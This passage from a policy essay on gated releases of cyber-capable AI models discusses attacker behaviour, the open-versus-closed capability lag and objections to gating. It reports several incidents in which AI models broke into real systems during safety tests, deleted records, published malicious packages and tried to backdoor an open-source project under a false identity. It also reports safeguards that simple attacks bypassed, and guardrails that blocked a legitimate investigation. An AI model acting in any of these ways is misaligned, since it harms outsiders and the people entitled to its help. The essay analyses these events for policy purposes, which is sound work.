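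Developers sometimes miss serious failures. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents had missed the relevant set. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

### Why honest users reveal little about attackers

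The rule of three applies only to future tasks that resemble the ones in the preview, and attackers deliberately look for requests that don't. Once an attacker finds one that works, they can repeat it and share it with others. Such a request may work nearly every time, even if no honest customer would try it in 280,000 tasks.

The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners helped evaluate the model's safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Researchers at Anthropic later tested the model's safeguards in simulations and found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

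The same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison may make Claude look safer than it is, since Anthropic competes with Z.ai and can prepare its own models for attacks its staff know about. But that doesn't account for a failure rate of 64% or more in Z.ai's model, and Z.ai did not fix the problem after two weeks with vetted partners. It may have had little reason to try, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

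A developer learns more about attackers by asking people to imitate them than by watching ordinary customers. One skilled red teamer who spends a day trying to break a filter can reveal more about it than thousands of customers whose requests are nothing like those it is meant to block. Red teamers can miss weaknesses too, but they test the kinds of requests an attacker would make.

### How much time a gate buys

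Vetting gives defenders a lead only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, most likely one with open weights. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the lag between the best open model and the first closed model to reach the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The lag varies a lot between models. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

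Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, the area that led to most of the 2026 restrictions. Barry's October paper, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a slightly lower estimate in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap had widened again. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that these models are much cheaper to run, and reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time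 to prepare.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similarly strong at building complete attacks without human help. If they are right, Project Glasswing's members had a lead of less than five months.

Some commentators had given up on restricting access even before that. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody could limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that GLM-5.2, which it said had matched Mythos at finding bugs, "reframes the entire restriction strategy".

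Calling the restriction on Mythos Preview "moot" goes too far. Anthropic had restricted the model more for its skill at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was still several months behind the best closed models overall. That lag is useful to an organisation that can repair its systems in that time.

But the defenders' lead doesn't grow. If open models stay six months behind, attackers always have roughly the abilities that vetted defenders had six months earlier, and an organisation that takes eight months to replace old equipment never catches up. The lag also limits the uplift term in the formula, because the alternative to a restricted model is now a fairly strong open one.

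Holding back the weights for a short time offers even less protection. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation covers only the version the developer tested, while others can retrain a downloaded model, connect it to new tools and republish the result. Two weeks of testing can inform the decision to publish but doesn't protect anyone afterwards.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing has the largest measured benefit of these limited releases. Fasano and colleagues report that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

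We can't tell from this figure alone how many attacks the project prevented. That also depends on how many of the flaws the software's owners repaired in time, and how many of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have found. If the owners repaired 60% and attackers would have found one in ten of those, the project would have closed 600 flaws that attackers could have used. If the shares were 30% and one in 100, it would have closed 30.

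A security fix can also help attackers before it helps users. Browser developers often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to work out the original flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. For about $1,000 per attack, the model turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases whose users had not yet received the fixes. The attacks could expose a user's files and saved passwords.

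A programme that finds thousands of flaws therefore also needs fast updates, which some organisations can't provide. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* credits Glasswing with buying time but not with solving the problem of the technology's spread, and notes that Anthropic itself expected securing critical infrastructure to take years.

The benefits of the other limited releases are much harder to measure. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a count of flaws fixed during the GPT-5.6 or Gemini 4 previews, or a comparison of safeguards before and after the previews.

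This makes it hard to say how much developers learn from their first outside users. The clearest examples of experience changing a safeguard or test come from public release and internal use instead. Anthropic added a new classifier for Fable 5 after the public release, and OpenAI created new tests for long-running tasks based on use by its own staff.

### When testing causes harm

The formula at the start of this section covers only misuse, in which a person intends harm. In 2026, models also broke into real systems during safety tests, though nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the exercise.

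Anthropic described four such incidents in September. They happened in cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner built and Anthropic regularly ran before releases. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
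| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Confused a real company with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then stopped when it realised that they were real |

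Anthropic considered the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger evidence, the model still attacked unless the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July. It gave models open internet access on purpose and ran one exercise 122 times. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

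In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used a false identity to support it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute also warned against treating the 19 actions as 19 separate breaches, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of them.

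When Anthropic replayed the attempt from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of runs, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The institute found that the model often continued even after learning that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

These incidents show that a developer's estimate of a failure rate depends heavily on the test setting. Models acted against outsiders in 8% of the institute's runs, but the same fault might never appear in 280,000 ordinary tasks. Anthropic did not find misbehaviour this severe in its own audits before release because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

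A limit on customers would not have prevented any of this. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented it, and the safeguards that the testers had switched off might have too. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testers need to switch such filters off to measure what a model can do, so they have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

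In response to the incidents, Anthropic added tests for this behaviour, improved its monitoring and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A 30% rate is still high, and the newer models may have behaved differently because they correctly believed they were in a simulation.

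### Objections to gating

Charging for access does not vet users. Zvi Mowshowitz and Miles Brundage both raised this objection to deep research, and the stolen access keys support it. Charging has practical advantages, but they justify it mainly as a way to ration an expensive product.

Early access favours large firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* described Glasswing as an "elite and limited commercial consortium". Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai has gone further, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to the restricted tools.

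Anthropic's best reply is that repairs to shared software also protect people who could never have joined, and Just Security notes that the company included non-profit open-source security organisations. This helps a small company with its own custom programs much less, because nobody at Apple or Microsoft will check those programs.

**Early access favours one country.** The US government at first allowed only American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 partly on behalf of its partners abroad. It is fair to start with domestic organisations because officials can check them more easily. But a hospital in Poland may run the same software as one in Ohio and face the same attackers, so the case for a national limit weakens the longer it lasts.

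**Staff use the model before any release restrictions apply.** Transformer raised this objection after the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the four models in Anthropic's incidents was also internal. The objection is correct, and a developer can address it only with controls inside the company, such as OpenAI's reviews before internal use.

**A restriction can serve as marketing**, because a developer may benefit from a reputation for having built something too powerful to sell. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, came close to saying this when he said that Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington he had created "a cyber weapon called Mythos" and got everyone worried. But Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during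 cybersecurity review*.

Outside testing is the best check on exaggerated claims about a model's capabilities. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was unusually capable, but also found clear limits. A company can still limit a release for both safety and publicity, and the danger can be real even if the publicity helps the company.

**Defenders without access lose time.** In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the United States restricted defenders' access to its best model just as attackers got an open model that was nearly as good. He expects criminals to build a black market around such open models, similar to the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

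Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence for this objection. An American company's models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack.

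Developers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, but an organisation often discovers it needs such help only after someone has broken in. A fast emergency route for verified victims would address that without opening the model to everyone. It would need staff who could check a request within hours, and attackers could try to get access by posing as victims.
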